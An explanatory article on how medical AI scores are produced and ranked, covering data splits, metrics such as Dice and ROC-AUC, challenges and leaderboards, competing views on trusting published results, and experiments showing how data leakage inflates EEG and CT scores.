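# Reproducibility of published scores and the use of leaderboards in medical AI

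## How medical AI scores are produced, published and ranked

Medical AI is the use of machine learning to read medical scans such as MRI and CT, microscope slides, and biosignals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG) of the heart and the electroencephalogram (EEG) of the brain. Researchers mostly compare methods by score. They run a method on a dataset that other groups also use, measure how well its output agrees with answers from medical experts, and publish the score beside those of earlier methods. Leaderboards are public rankings of methods by score. How informative a score is depends on how it was produced.

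A hypothetical model reads brain MRI scans. For each patient, it outputs a number from 0 to 1, higher when a tumour is more likely, and outlines any tumour it finds. Its developers have scans of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a tumour that radiologists have outlined by hand.

### Splitting the data

A model can memorise the patients it learned from, so its score on them means little. Developers therefore divide the patients into three sets. The model learns from a training set of, say, 600 people. Developers use a validation set of 200 to make choices such as which version to keep and when to stop training. The last 200 people form the test set, which developers keep out of training and use only to measure performance. *ABR-DeepLabV3+* (2026), a paper on outlining brain tumours in MRI, used shares of about 80, 10 and 10 percent and ran the test only after settling on a final model.

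A model's score can depend heavily on what its developers shuffle when they split the data into training and test sets. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and EEG researchers usually cut a long recording into short windows. *The role of data partitioning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) uses an Alzheimer's dataset of 17,252 windows from 88 people. Shuffling the windows puts pieces of the same person's recording in both sets, and a model can then do well by recognising the person. This is one form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model, or affects its developers' choices, before the test. A subject-wise split prevents this by keeping each person's data in only one set. The brain-tumour paper uses one, but many papers don't. *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review of AI for images taken inside the heart's arteries,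 found that only 16 of 39 papers had split their data by patient.

Del Pup and colleagues note that EEG datasets seldom have more than a few dozen people, or a hundred at most, and a test set taken from so few gives an unreliable score. Cross-validation addresses this by testing on everybody in turn. The developers of the tumour model could divide their 1,000 patients into five parts, or folds, of 200, train on four folds, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. They would then report the average of the five scores. When each fold holds a single person, researchers call the procedure leave-one-subject-out.

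Training a neural network takes many passes through the data, and developers usually stop when the score on held-out cases no longer improves. In plain cross-validation, if the only held-out cases are the fold that also supplies the published score, the developers have used the test data to choose when to stop. Nested cross-validation avoids this by splitting the remaining data again into training and validation parts for each test fold, which is not used until the final evaluation. With five folds, using each of the four remaining folds for validation in turn takes 20 training runs, compared with five for plain cross-validation.

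The terminology is also inconsistent. Many papers call the held-out fold a "validation set" even when the final score comes from it. Five-fold training can be used to measure performance or to produce several models that are then combined. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, trained a prostate-cancer detector on 3,050 cases in five folds, combined the five resulting models into one system, and tested it on 300 cases from another institution. A reader who sees "five-fold cross-validation" in a methods section has to check which use it refers to.

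### The scores

Suppose the tumour model's developers flag every patient whose number exceeds 0.5. On the 200 test patients they get this table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Model flags a tumour | Model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patients with a tumour | 32 | 8 |
| 160 patients without one | 16 | 144 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients that the model classifies correctly, which here is (32 + 144) / 200, or 88%. Sensitivity is the share of tumour patients that it flags, which is 32 / 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of tumour-free patients that it does not flag, which is 144 / 160, or 90%. Accuracy alone can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. A program that never flags anyone would reach 80% accuracy on these patients, with a sensitivity of zero.

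All three numbers depend on the cut-off of 0.5. *Deep Learning for fully automatic detection, segmentation, and Gleason Grade estimation* (2021), a paper on prostate cancer, illustrates this with two extreme cut-offs. At 0.01 a model flags nearly every lesion, so sensitivity is very high and specificity very low; at 0.99 the reverse happens. ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off because it summarises performance across all of them. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against one minus specificity, and it equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a model gives three tumour patients scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two healthy people scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the tumour patient scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

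The usual measure for outlines (called segmentations) is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If the radiologist's outline covers 1,000 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), the model's covers 900, and 760 belong to both, then Dice is 1,520 / 1,900, or 0.80. The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). The same error lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates. A model that misses five voxels of a 1,000-voxel tumour and makes no other mistake scores 0.997, but the same miss on a ten-voxel tumour gives 0.67. A Dice score of 0.80 may therefore be poor for a liver but good for a tiny lesion.

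Papers use different names for the same performance measure. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for choosing such measures, lists the F1 score as another name for Dice and "true negative rate" as another name for specificity.

### Where the rankings come from

The tumour model's 0.80 will probably appear first in a results table in the developers' own paper, with one row for each method. The rows for existing methods are the baselines for judging the new one. The developers can run the baselines themselves on the same split or use copied numbers, meaning scores from earlier papers. They also choose which baselines to include, and that choice can make a method look better than it is. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) cites work on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans in which convolutional neural networks did no better than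 support vector machines, an older and simpler technique. Readers could not have seen this in a table that included only neural networks.

Websites that collect scores from many papers produce a second sort of ranking. The best known was Papers with Code. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that it launched in 2018, accepted results from authors and third parties, and disappeared in mid-2025, and that its historical results tables cannot be fully recovered. An engineer at the AI company Hugging Face relaunched it under the same name in May 2026. He writes in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) that AI adds the evaluation results to each submitted paper, and that the site had about 3,000 results after its first week. Such sites compile scores that other people measured, and those scores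 may not be comparable. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a project from outside medicine that builds its ranking automatically from the source files of papers, warns that results from different protocols or metrics may end up in one list, and that deciding whether two results are compatible is hard even for humans.

A challenge is a public competition in which teams solve the same task and the organisers, rather than the teams, score the results. The organisers score every team on the same cases with the same program, normally using a hidden test set whose answers only they have.

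### The 2007 liver and caudate competition

Medical imaging researchers took up challenges because they had no good way to choose between published methods. Van Ginneken, Heimann and Styner (2007) open *3D Segmentation in the Clinic* with Keith Price's 1986 complaint that computer vision suffered from "a dearth of good evaluations and comparisons". They thought the complaint still applied two decades later. Researchers were developing more methods and claiming that more and more of them worked on any organ, and many groups struggled to get enough scans with expert outlines. Shared collections of brain, lung and retinal images already existed, and Japan had held a liver competition. The three organisers set up their own competition as a workshop at the 2007 conference on Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention (MICCAI). The two tasks were to outline the liver in CT scans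 and the caudate nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, in MRI.

The organisers had 40 liver scans. They gave teams 20 with expert outlines for training and ten without outlines as a test set, and teams sent back their own outlines for scoring. The organisers kept the last ten scans until the day of the workshop, when teams had three hours to return results. They wanted this second test because a team that has the test scans in advance can tune its method to them, even unintentionally and without seeing the expert outlines.

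A competition needs a single ranking, but no single measure was enough, because an outline can have exactly the right volume and still be in the wrong place. The organisers therefore combined five measures: overlap error, volume difference, and three distances between the surfaces of the two outlines. On each measure, a perfect liver outline earned 100 points and a typical human result earned 75, and points fell linearly with error to a minimum of zero. The human figure for overlap error was 6.4%, so an error of 12.8% earned 50 points and an error of 25.6% or more earned none. The human results came from a medical student who had never outlined a liver before, so 75 points was not the limit of what an entry could achieve.

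The student's overlap error converts to a Dice score of roughly 0.97. For the caudate, trained operators had an overlap error of 15.8%, or a Dice score of about 0.91. Part of the gap between the two scores again comes from the penalty that overlap measures place on small structures, and part from experts disagreeing about where the caudate ends.

Forty-four teams registered, and more than half submitted results. The format spread quickly. NA-MIC's *2009 prostate segmentation challenge MICCAI* had the same two rounds, with new cases on the day, and gave extra points to teams that published their code. Under the 2007 rules, teams could add their own training scans, so a high place could reflect better data as well as a better method.

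### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, including many on medical images, guards against tuning in another way. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part, then releases all the cases mixed together and without answers. Teams submit predictions for every case without knowing which part each belongs to. The server scores both parts but shows only the public score, which determines a team's place on the leaderboard while the competition runs. The private scores, revealed at the end, decide the winner. Before the deadline, each competitor picks a few submissions, usually two, to count in the final ranking, according to a Kaggle handbook from the publisher Packt. Some competitions ask for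 code instead of a file of predictions.

Teams often change rank when the private scores appear, some because they tuned their models to the public cases. But Roelofs and colleagues point out that noise alone can also cause large changes when many teams have nearly equal scores. The changes also depend on how the organisers divide the cases. In a 2014 competition on decoding brain recordings, the test data came from only seven people and the organisers divided it by person, so the public and private scores measured performance on different people.

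### Three ways to check a score

Suppose another group doubts the tumour model's score of 0.80. It can re-run the authors' released code to see whether it gives the published score. It can reimplement the method from the published description and test the new version. Or it can test the model on patients the authors never saw. People call all three "reproducing" the result, and the literature has several overlapping sets of names for them.

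López-Moreno and colleagues follow the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in calling a result "reproduced" if it was obtained with the original authors' materials and "replicated" if it was obtained without them. They do not count asking a coding agent to translate the authors' repository into another language as replication. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), by McDermott and colleagues, distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos use a similar scheme in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022).

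| Check | What changes | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | As little as possible | Reproduced (ACM); technical; exact |
| Reimplementation | The code | Replicated (ACM) |
| New random seeds, new splits or similar patients | The sample | Statistical |
| Patients from other hospitals or populations | The setting | Conceptual |

Colliot and colleagues add a fourth sense, measurement reproducibility, which means that a method produces the same result for two scans of one patient. The 2007 organisers tested this with ten caudate scans of one healthy woman, taken at five sites.

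A re-run can fail to match a published score for mundane reasons, because identical numbers require the same data, code, splits and random seeds, and sometimes even the same model of graphics processor. Often a re-run is impossible because the data or code is not public. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched thousands of health AI papers from 2018 to 2024 by keyword and found that 74% relied on private data or shared no code. A hand check of 30 papers showed that the search had missed many public datasets. But only 23% of those 30 papers shared code, so missing code alone would account for a figure of about 74%.

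A method can sometimes be reimplemented successfully even when nobody can run the original code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, cite an attempt by the researcher Edward Raff to rebuild 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their code. He counted an attempt as a success if at least three quarters of a paper's claims held up. By that measure he succeeded with 63.5% of the papers, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Hicsonmez and colleagues also note that page limits leave some implementation details in the code alone, and that code and paper sometimes disagree. Running such code may return the published score even though a careful reimplementation from the text falls short. Re-running the code can also give a lower score if the authors released it without a step that had raised their result, such as combining the outputs of several models.

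A model whose score can be reproduced may still fail on new patients. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe chest X-ray collections in which some images of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the drain that doctors had inserted to treat it. A model that learns to spot drains will score well in a re-run, and may score just as well in a reimplementation that uses the same images, but it will miss patients who have just arrived at the hospital because they don't have a drain yet. Conversely, a released model might work well on a hospital's own patients even though the training data are private and no outsider can repeat the training.

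## Four views on what published scores are worth

Researchers disagree about what would make a published score worth trusting. Some want organisers to measure every method on the same hidden cases. Some think authors can keep testing their own methods if they do it more carefully. Others want outsiders to do the testing, and still others doubt that doctors can learn much from even a flawlessly measured score. Many hold more than one of these views.

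### Measuring everyone on the same hidden cases

A group that tests its own method chooses the data, the performance measure and the competing methods, and decides when to stop. If the developers of the tumour model try 20 versions and publish only the best, readers can't tell how much of its score was luck. This can happen without dishonesty, and a public dataset doesn't prevent it. The 2022 review *Developing image analysis methods for digital pathology* points out that the algorithm a group publishes will inevitably be the one that "worked".

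Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call the problem the "self-assessment trap". Gustavo Stolovitzky is from the DREAM Challenges, a long series of biomedical competitions. The paper's solution is a challenge, which takes these choices away from the competing teams, so none of them can swap in a more flattering test.

The arrangement is older than medical AI. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted it for machine translation in 1986. Statistics Views' *A Common Task Framework (CTF) for objective comparison of spatial prediction methodologies* recounts that the statistician David Donoho called it the "secret sauce" of machine learning in a 2015 talk. Its supporters' favourite example is CASP, a competition in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that has run every two years since 1994. Only the organisers know the true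 shapes when teams submit their predictions, so when the AI system AlphaFold did far better there than any earlier method, nobody could attribute the result to tuning on the answers.

Challenge organisers have since closed some loopholes. If teams submit their program instead of its output, they never receive the test cases. *On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* (2025) argues that this makes the comparison fairer because teams can't cheat or tune to those cases. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) describes a 2025 competition whose organisers went further and trained the teams' models themselves. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024) recommends allowing each team only one submission on the final, fresh test set.

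D. Sculley and colleagues make the boldest claim. Their position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), is about generative AI in general, and they have an interest in competitions because they work or have worked at Kaggle. They consider leakage the worst danger in any evaluation, and they would treat a test as leaked once anyone has put its data online or sent it to a model over a network. In a competition, independent teams attempt the same task in parallel during a fixed period, so all of them can face a test that is still new. If evaluators have to choose, Sculley and colleagues would put robustness ahead of reproducibility. The two can conflict because nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions once it is no longer new.

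Chung, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenChallenges*, call challenges "indispensable instruments" for evaluating methods. They want the field to maintain challenge datasets and results permanently, as geneticists maintain reference genomes. They add that challenges let newcomers work with medical data that would otherwise stay private. They admit that public information about many challenges is poor and often omits even the performance measure.

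### Repairing the way authors test their own methods

A challenge can only test the teams that enter it, on the task its organisers chose. Researchers will keep publishing results outside challenges, and some think those results can become trustworthy too. They argue that scores mislead for known reasons, most of which authors and reviewers can address.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina trace much of the trouble to incentives. Researchers need publications, and journals and conferences favour new methods with record scores. The score then becomes a target and stops being a good measure, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, a researcher who adjusts a method after each look at its cross-validation score will slowly fit it to the test folds, even if every run keeps training and test data apart. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this "overfitting by observer".

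Their remedies start with the experiment. Authors should set the test data aside before processing anything, and document how they chose the model's settings without using those data. The test set should have at least several hundred cases, ideally thousands, and the paper should give a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the score is. The baselines should include the best recent methods, older ones, and whatever doctors already use, even if it involves no images.

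Varoquaux and Cheplygina also want a stricter standard for calling something an improvement. With enough test cases, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant, so they favour testing whether the gain exceeds a meaningful threshold, as some clinical trials do. They also suggest that journals review a study's plan and accept the paper before anyone knows the results, which would remove the reward for a lucky score. They don't think any of these measures would completely solve the problem.

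Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examine the claim that a new method outperforms the best existing ones. Authors often support this claim with two averages, the higher one in bold. Whether the difference means anything depends on its size, the number of test cases, and how often the two methods succeed and fail on the same cases. Christodoulou and colleagues want authors to analyse the difference properly, report how much their results vary, and use larger test sets. They also give reviewers charts for estimating how likely it is that a claimed improvement is false. The charts require only the published scores and the size of the test set, so a reviewer can make a first estimate without the authors' data or cooperation. The researchers' institute, the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), offers an online tool on the same subject, as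 its *Publication and Citation* explains.

In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on baselines. They argue that researchers often give a new method advantages unrelated to its new idea, such as extra training data, a larger graphics processor or an ensemble of 20 models, and then credit the idea with the whole gain. They say the baseline should have the same advantages and be set up well. Because somebody else's method is hard to set up well by hand, they recommend baselines that configure themselves. They have a stake in this advice because they developed nnU-Net, a program that automatically configures a U-Net, the standard type of neural network for outlining structures in scans. But the need for equal advantages and good setup doesn't depend on which program people use.

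The choice of dataset also matters. A higher score is weak evidence that a method is better if all methods score almost the same on the dataset, or if one method's score varies more from fold to fold than the methods differ from each other. Isensee and colleagues think better practice will require a "cultural shift", in which researchers value careful validation as much as new network designs.

### Letting somebody else do the testing

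All of these repairs rely on authors, and readers often can't check whether they were made. Luis Martí-Bonmatí, of La Fe hospital in Valencia, drew a stricter conclusion at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*, he said that there should "maybe be no paper" on AI developments without independent validation, and then called it "mandatory". The "maybe" suggests that he was raising an idea more than proposing a rule. He complained that after publication the data disappear and nobody deposits the code, but other researchers still cite the result and build on it.

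"Independent validation" could mean re-running the analysis on the same data or testing the model on new patients. Martí-Bonmatí also wants journals to consider requiring authors to deposit their data, so that outsiders can re-run the analysis and look for mistakes. But a re-run would not expose a model that had learned to spot chest drains rather than the disease, so some researchers want tests on new patients.

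Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, make the fullest case for independent head-to-head testing of products already on the market. A national screening programme that wants to buy software for reading retinal photographs has to choose between companies that each tested their own product. Cleland and colleagues want independent researchers to run the competing products on the same images, none of which any company used in development, and to publish the results with the companies' names. They liken an earlier comparison of retinal screening systems, which withheld the names at the companies' request, to a cancer trial that finds a drug prolongs survival but doesn't name the drug.

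They concede that a company with good results of its own takes a commercial risk by entering another test, and that the companies willing to take part may not be typical. They reply that a favourable result from outsiders is more credible, and that a company can learn from an unfavourable one where its algorithm needs work. The incentives for doing the testing are also poor. AuntMinnieEurope reports that journals reject studies that only confirm an earlier result, because they contain nothing new.

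### Asking whether patients benefit

Suppose outsiders confirm that the tumour model finds 32 of 40 tumours, a sensitivity of 80%. Its usefulness would still depend on which eight it misses. If they are small, early tumours that radiologists also tend to miss, the model may add little to their work. If it finds those but misses eight large ones that any radiologist would notice, it could be very useful.

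Varoquaux and Cheplygina want better scores but don't think scores are enough. They regard a model in clinical use as a health intervention, which doctors should ultimately test in a randomised trial that measures patients' health rather than prediction accuracy. Some effects appear only in practice: even an imperfect model might free staff to spend more time on difficult cases, while a good one might make doctors overconfident and lead to more diagnostic errors.

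A further doubt is that models can answer medical questions correctly for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model given a chest X-ray and a note about a patient with a cough and fever. Because these symptoms often accompany pneumonia in its training data, the model might answer "pneumonia" without using the X-ray and still earn full marks. Gu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, conclude that medical benchmark scores "do not directly reflect real-world readiness". They also worry about the effect on future models, since developers train and optimise models with benchmarks in mind.

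Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the tasks used to test medical AI. In a 2025 Science News interview, *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she says that language models are mostly tested on medical exam questions because these are the easiest tests to find. Hospitals want the models for other jobs, such as summarising doctors' notes, and the less a test resembles the job, the harder it is to know how a model will fail. She adds that multiple-choice questions don't measure how well human doctors perform either. Raji would keep shared benchmarks, but wants researchers to build them from real requests and from the way hospitals use the systems.

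### Where the views fit together and where they clash

These views are largely compatible. Suppose the tumour model's Dice score is 0.80 and a rival's is 0.79. A challenge could measure both on the same scans, a statistician could work out whether the 0.01 gap is likely to be luck, another hospital could test both models on its own patients, and a trial could show whether either helps. A challenge with a hidden test set is already a form of independent evaluation, at least if the teams did not choose the patients whose cases it uses.

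The same people often appear on several sides, and the researchers discussed here think challenges need fixing as much as papers do. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend blinded challenges because a hidden test set reduces the winner's curse, the tendency of the best score among many to be partly luck. Varoquaux and Lena Maier-Hein are both senior authors of the paper by Christodoulou and colleagues. Maier-Hein also led *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018), which credits challenges with making fair comparison possible but calls for much better quality control. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) calls challenges the "de facto standard" and offers software for analysing their results properly.

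The views also conflict, for example over whether data should be public. Martí-Bonmatí wants authors to deposit their data so that others can check the results, while Sculley and colleagues consider a test compromised once its data are online. Organisers can publish the training cases and hide the test cases, but then outsiders can't check the hidden answers for errors.

Another view is based on the fact that a leaderboard ranks finished systems. Isensee and colleagues note that teams may combine different numbers of models or process their outputs differently, so the table can show how well the best system performs without showing which idea made it better. To find out, researchers often run their own comparisons, for which Isensee and colleagues recommend five-fold cross-validation, ideally on datasets that weren't used to develop the method. Anyone who distrusts self-assessment will notice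 that this lets researchers test their own methods again. Bosma and colleagues similarly describe challenges as "bias-free evaluation", but want repeated training runs before anyone names the best training method, because chance affects each run. A hospital buying one finished model can ignore that variation.

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner rejects the main claim made for challenges. In *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), he asks readers to imagine 100 people each flipping a fair coin ten times. Each person has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more heads, so around five will do it, and each may believe their coin is special. The chance that at least one person succeeds is above 99%. He thinks competition winners are often in the same position. Limiting each team to one submission stops a team from trying 100 models and keeping the luckiest, but 100 teams submitting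 one model each have the same effect. He calls this "overfitting of the crowds". Stolovitzky and colleagues concede part of the point, writing that hundreds of entries weaken the statistical significance of the results.

The coin example exaggerates the problem for large test sets. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has only a 17% chance of reaching eight heads in ten flips, so at least one of 99 fair coins could easily land more heads. Over 1,000 flips each, the biased coin would almost certainly land more heads than any of them. The argument is therefore strongest when the test set is small or the leading teams are close together. Oakden-Rayner says the statistics in his essay are illustrations, not accurate estimates.

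Hidden test sets also leave a lot of power with the people who choose the cases. *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging* argues that platforms decide who can host a competition, and organisers decide what counts as diverse data and as a generalisable model.

### The questions that divide them

Six questions, most of them open to measurement, decide how much weight each view deserves.

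1. Are published scores inflated? If authors seldom leak test information, letting them test their own methods does little harm. If leakage is common and readers can't see it, better statistics won't be enough. The calculation by Christodoulou and colleagues, for example, starts from the reported scores and would take an inflated one at face value.

2. Do results tables compare like with like? A copied number may come from a different split or a different version of the dataset, and a weak baseline may have had less tuning than the new method. A table can then mislead even if every number in it is correct.

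3. Are small gains more than chance? Two honest scores on the same test can differ because of the patients who happened to be in it, or because of the random seed. Independent evaluators face this problem as much as authors do.

4. Do gains survive when somebody else runs the methods? If they usually do, requiring independent validation before publication would add cost and delay for little benefit. If they often vanish, the cause matters, since authors can fix weak baselines themselves but may never notice a mistake in their own code.

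5. Do hidden test sets cure the trouble? They make it much harder for a team to tune its model to the answers. It is less clear that the team in first place has the best method, or that its model will do as well on patients from another hospital.

6. Does a high and reproducible score show medical ability? If it does, the remaining work is to measure scores properly. If it doesn't, researchers could settle the other five questions and still not know whether a model helps patients.

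## Scores inflated by leakage, and scores that arithmetic rules out

Many published scores are too high because of data leakage. The best evidence comes from EEG research, where several groups have trained the same model with and without leakage and compared the scores. Leakage also affects fields outside medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers from 17 fields that together identified leakage in 294 studies. They treat this number as a minimum. Fields use different names for the same mistakes, which makes a systematic search hard, and most of the reviewers read only the papers, so they missed errors in the code. The number also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the studies weren't a representative sample.

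### How information about the test cases gets in

The most familiar form of leakage occurs when pieces of one person's recording, or slices of one person's scan, are in both the training and test sets. A subject-wise split prevents this. This leakage does most harm in diagnosis tasks, where each person has a single label, ill or healthy, so a model can get the right answer by recognising someone from the training set and repeating their label.

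Researchers can also leak information while they prepare the data. EEG studies often compute hundreds of measurements (features) per person and keep only those that best separate the ill from the healthy. Suppose a study has 20 people and 1,000 worthless features, each set to "high" or "low" for each person by a coin toss. By luck, about 21 features will match the diagnosis in at least 15 of the 20 people. If the researcher keeps those 21 and only then sets five people aside as a test set, each feature will match about three quarters of the test diagnoses on average, and a model that uses them will seem to work. If the researcher sets the five people aside first and selects features using the other 15, the average match in the test set is 50%. Varoquaux and Cheplygina report that some studies of ADHD from brain scans selected features on the full dataset.

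Oversampling causes a similar problem. When few people in a dataset have the disease, researchers often add artificial cases so that the model doesn't learn to predict "healthy" for everyone. The best-known technique, SMOTE, makes each new case by blending two similar real ones. This is harmless if researchers add the artificial cases only to the training set. If they add them before splitting the data, a test case may be a blend of two training patients, or a training case may be partly made from a test patient.

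The last common cause of leakage is tuning on the test data, either by hand or by using the test score to decide when to stop training. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite an experiment in which researchers who kept adjusting a model by hand got better-than-chance cross-validation scores on randomly generated data.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. One is the use of a feature that gives away the answer, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure. Another is an unrepresentative test set, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. They acknowledge that earlier work did not count such sampling bias as leakage, so their total partly reflects a broad definition.

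### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a neural network design from an earlier paper to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. They cut the recordings into two-second segments. When they shuffled the segments between the training and test sets, the network classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly. When they kept each person's segments in the same set, with the same recordings, network and training settings, accuracy fell to 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%). The network may therefore have been guessing, even though the Alzheimer's patients were ten years older on average, which might have helped it.

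Two studies repeated the comparison on other disorders. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used recordings of children with and without ADHD and of adults with and without Parkinson's disease. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) used three public schizophrenia datasets. The table shows their results for models that combine many decision trees, and Brookshire and colleagues' results for neural networks. Aggul's figures are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the others are plain accuracy. Guessing would give about 50% in every row.

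| Study | Task | People | Same people on both sides | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Epileptic seizures | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul | ADHD | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, first dataset | 84 | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, second dataset | 28 | 97.5% | 64.7% |
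| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, third dataset | 77 | 94.4% | 64.9% |

The drop ranges from 13 to 47 percentage points, but it can be smaller. When Racz and Csukly used a neural network on their first dataset, accuracy fell by only four points, from 85.3% to 81.3%, which could be chance. Because the drop varies so much, a reader can't correct a leaky score by subtracting a standard amount, and somebody has to rerun the experiment with a proper split.

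Leakage can also make scores look more precise than they are. Aggul's ten random shuffles of the ADHD data gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. When each child's data was kept in a single fold, the standard deviation across the eight folds was 15 points, partly because each fold tested only about 15 children. The shuffled data contained some 15,000 windows, but taking many windows from each child does not make up for testing fewer children.

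Leakage can inflate the scores of newer models too. Racz and Csukly also tested REVE, a foundation model for EEG, which its developers trained on a large collection of unlabelled recordings so that others could adapt it to many tasks. Its accuracy averaged 22.5 points higher across the three datasets when the same people appeared in both the training and test sets than when the two sets contained different people.

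If these models are recognising people, leakage should matter less when a person's identity doesn't reveal the answer. The seizure results fit this. Every patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, and the drop was 14 points, compared with 47 for Alzheimer's. Del Pup and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment. They trained more than 100,000 models, using four network designs, three tasks and five ways of splitting the data. When they shuffled the windows, three of the four networks came close to 100% on Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. When no person appeared in both the training and test data, the best network had a median balanced accuracy of 85.4% for Parkinson's and 58.1% for Alzheimer's, a task with three groups in which guessing gives 33%. The third task was to tell whether somebody was moving, or imagining moving, the left or right fist. Everybody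 had done all four of these, and how the data were split made far less difference.

Putting one person's data in both the training and test sets is sometimes legitimate. A brain-computer interface may be trained for the person who will use it, so the relevant score is the one on that person's later recordings. Such a score is misleading when researchers use it to claim that a model can diagnose new patients.

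### Slices of one patient's scan

The effect in imaging can be just as large. *CTSCAN* (Ivchenko, 2026) used 89 public chest CT scans, cut into 10,423 slices, to train networks that outline fluid and diseased areas in the chest. Shuffling the slices put all 89 patients in both the training and the test set. Neighbouring slices of one scan look much alike, so the training set contained something close to the right outline for most test slices. The network's average Dice score over three training runs was 0.667, but with each patient in only one set, the same network and training recipe scored 0.207. A second network design, a U-Net, fell from 0.710 to 0.247. Changes to the training recipe, the sort of improvement that papers often report, moved the Dice score by at most 0.03 under either split.

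The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the patient-separated test set had only ten patients, 78 of the 89 scans came from one collection, and the training was short. A more heavily tuned model reached 0.349 with patients separated, compared with 0.681 when slices were mixed, so the 0.207 is partly due to a weak model. The mixed split came from the project's own original code. The experiment is good evidence of how much this mistake can inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how many CT papers contain it.

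### Selecting features and stopping points with the test data

Selecting features before the split usually inflated accuracy less in Racz and Csukly's experiments. They first averaged each person's windows into one set of measurements, so that nobody could appear in both the training and test sets. They then kept only ten of the roughly 400 features. Using the test people's data to choose those ten raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. In a different analysis, where they kept half of the features, the effect was negligible. Chance has more influence when the selection is stricter, as in the coin-toss example.

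Del Pup and colleagues compared plain and nested cross-validation to measure how scores change when data from the people in the test set are used to decide when to stop training. With ten folds, the smallest network's median score on Parkinson's disease was 85.4% in plain cross-validation and 77.1% in nested.

The difference was often larger when each fold held one person. All of that person's windows have the same correct label, ill or healthy, so the score is the share of windows the model gives that label, and it can swing widely during training. Stopping training when that score peaks uses knowledge of the correct label. For Alzheimer's disease, the median score of the DeepConvNet network was 90.6% in plain leave-one-subject-out testing and about 52% in nested testing.

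This kind of leakage can change which method ranks first. On Parkinson's disease, DeepConvNet came first in plain leave-one-subject-out testing with a median of 100%, just ahead of the smallest network, ShallowConvNet, with 99.4%. In nested testing, DeepConvNet fell to about 82% and ShallowConvNet to about 88%. The larger networks generally lost more, probably because they can fit the people used for validation more closely. A results table based on plain cross-validation could therefore favour complicated methods even if every group made the same mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar effect in political science. Complex models had seemed much better than decades-old statistical models at predicting civil wars, but the advantage largely disappeared once the leakage was corrected.

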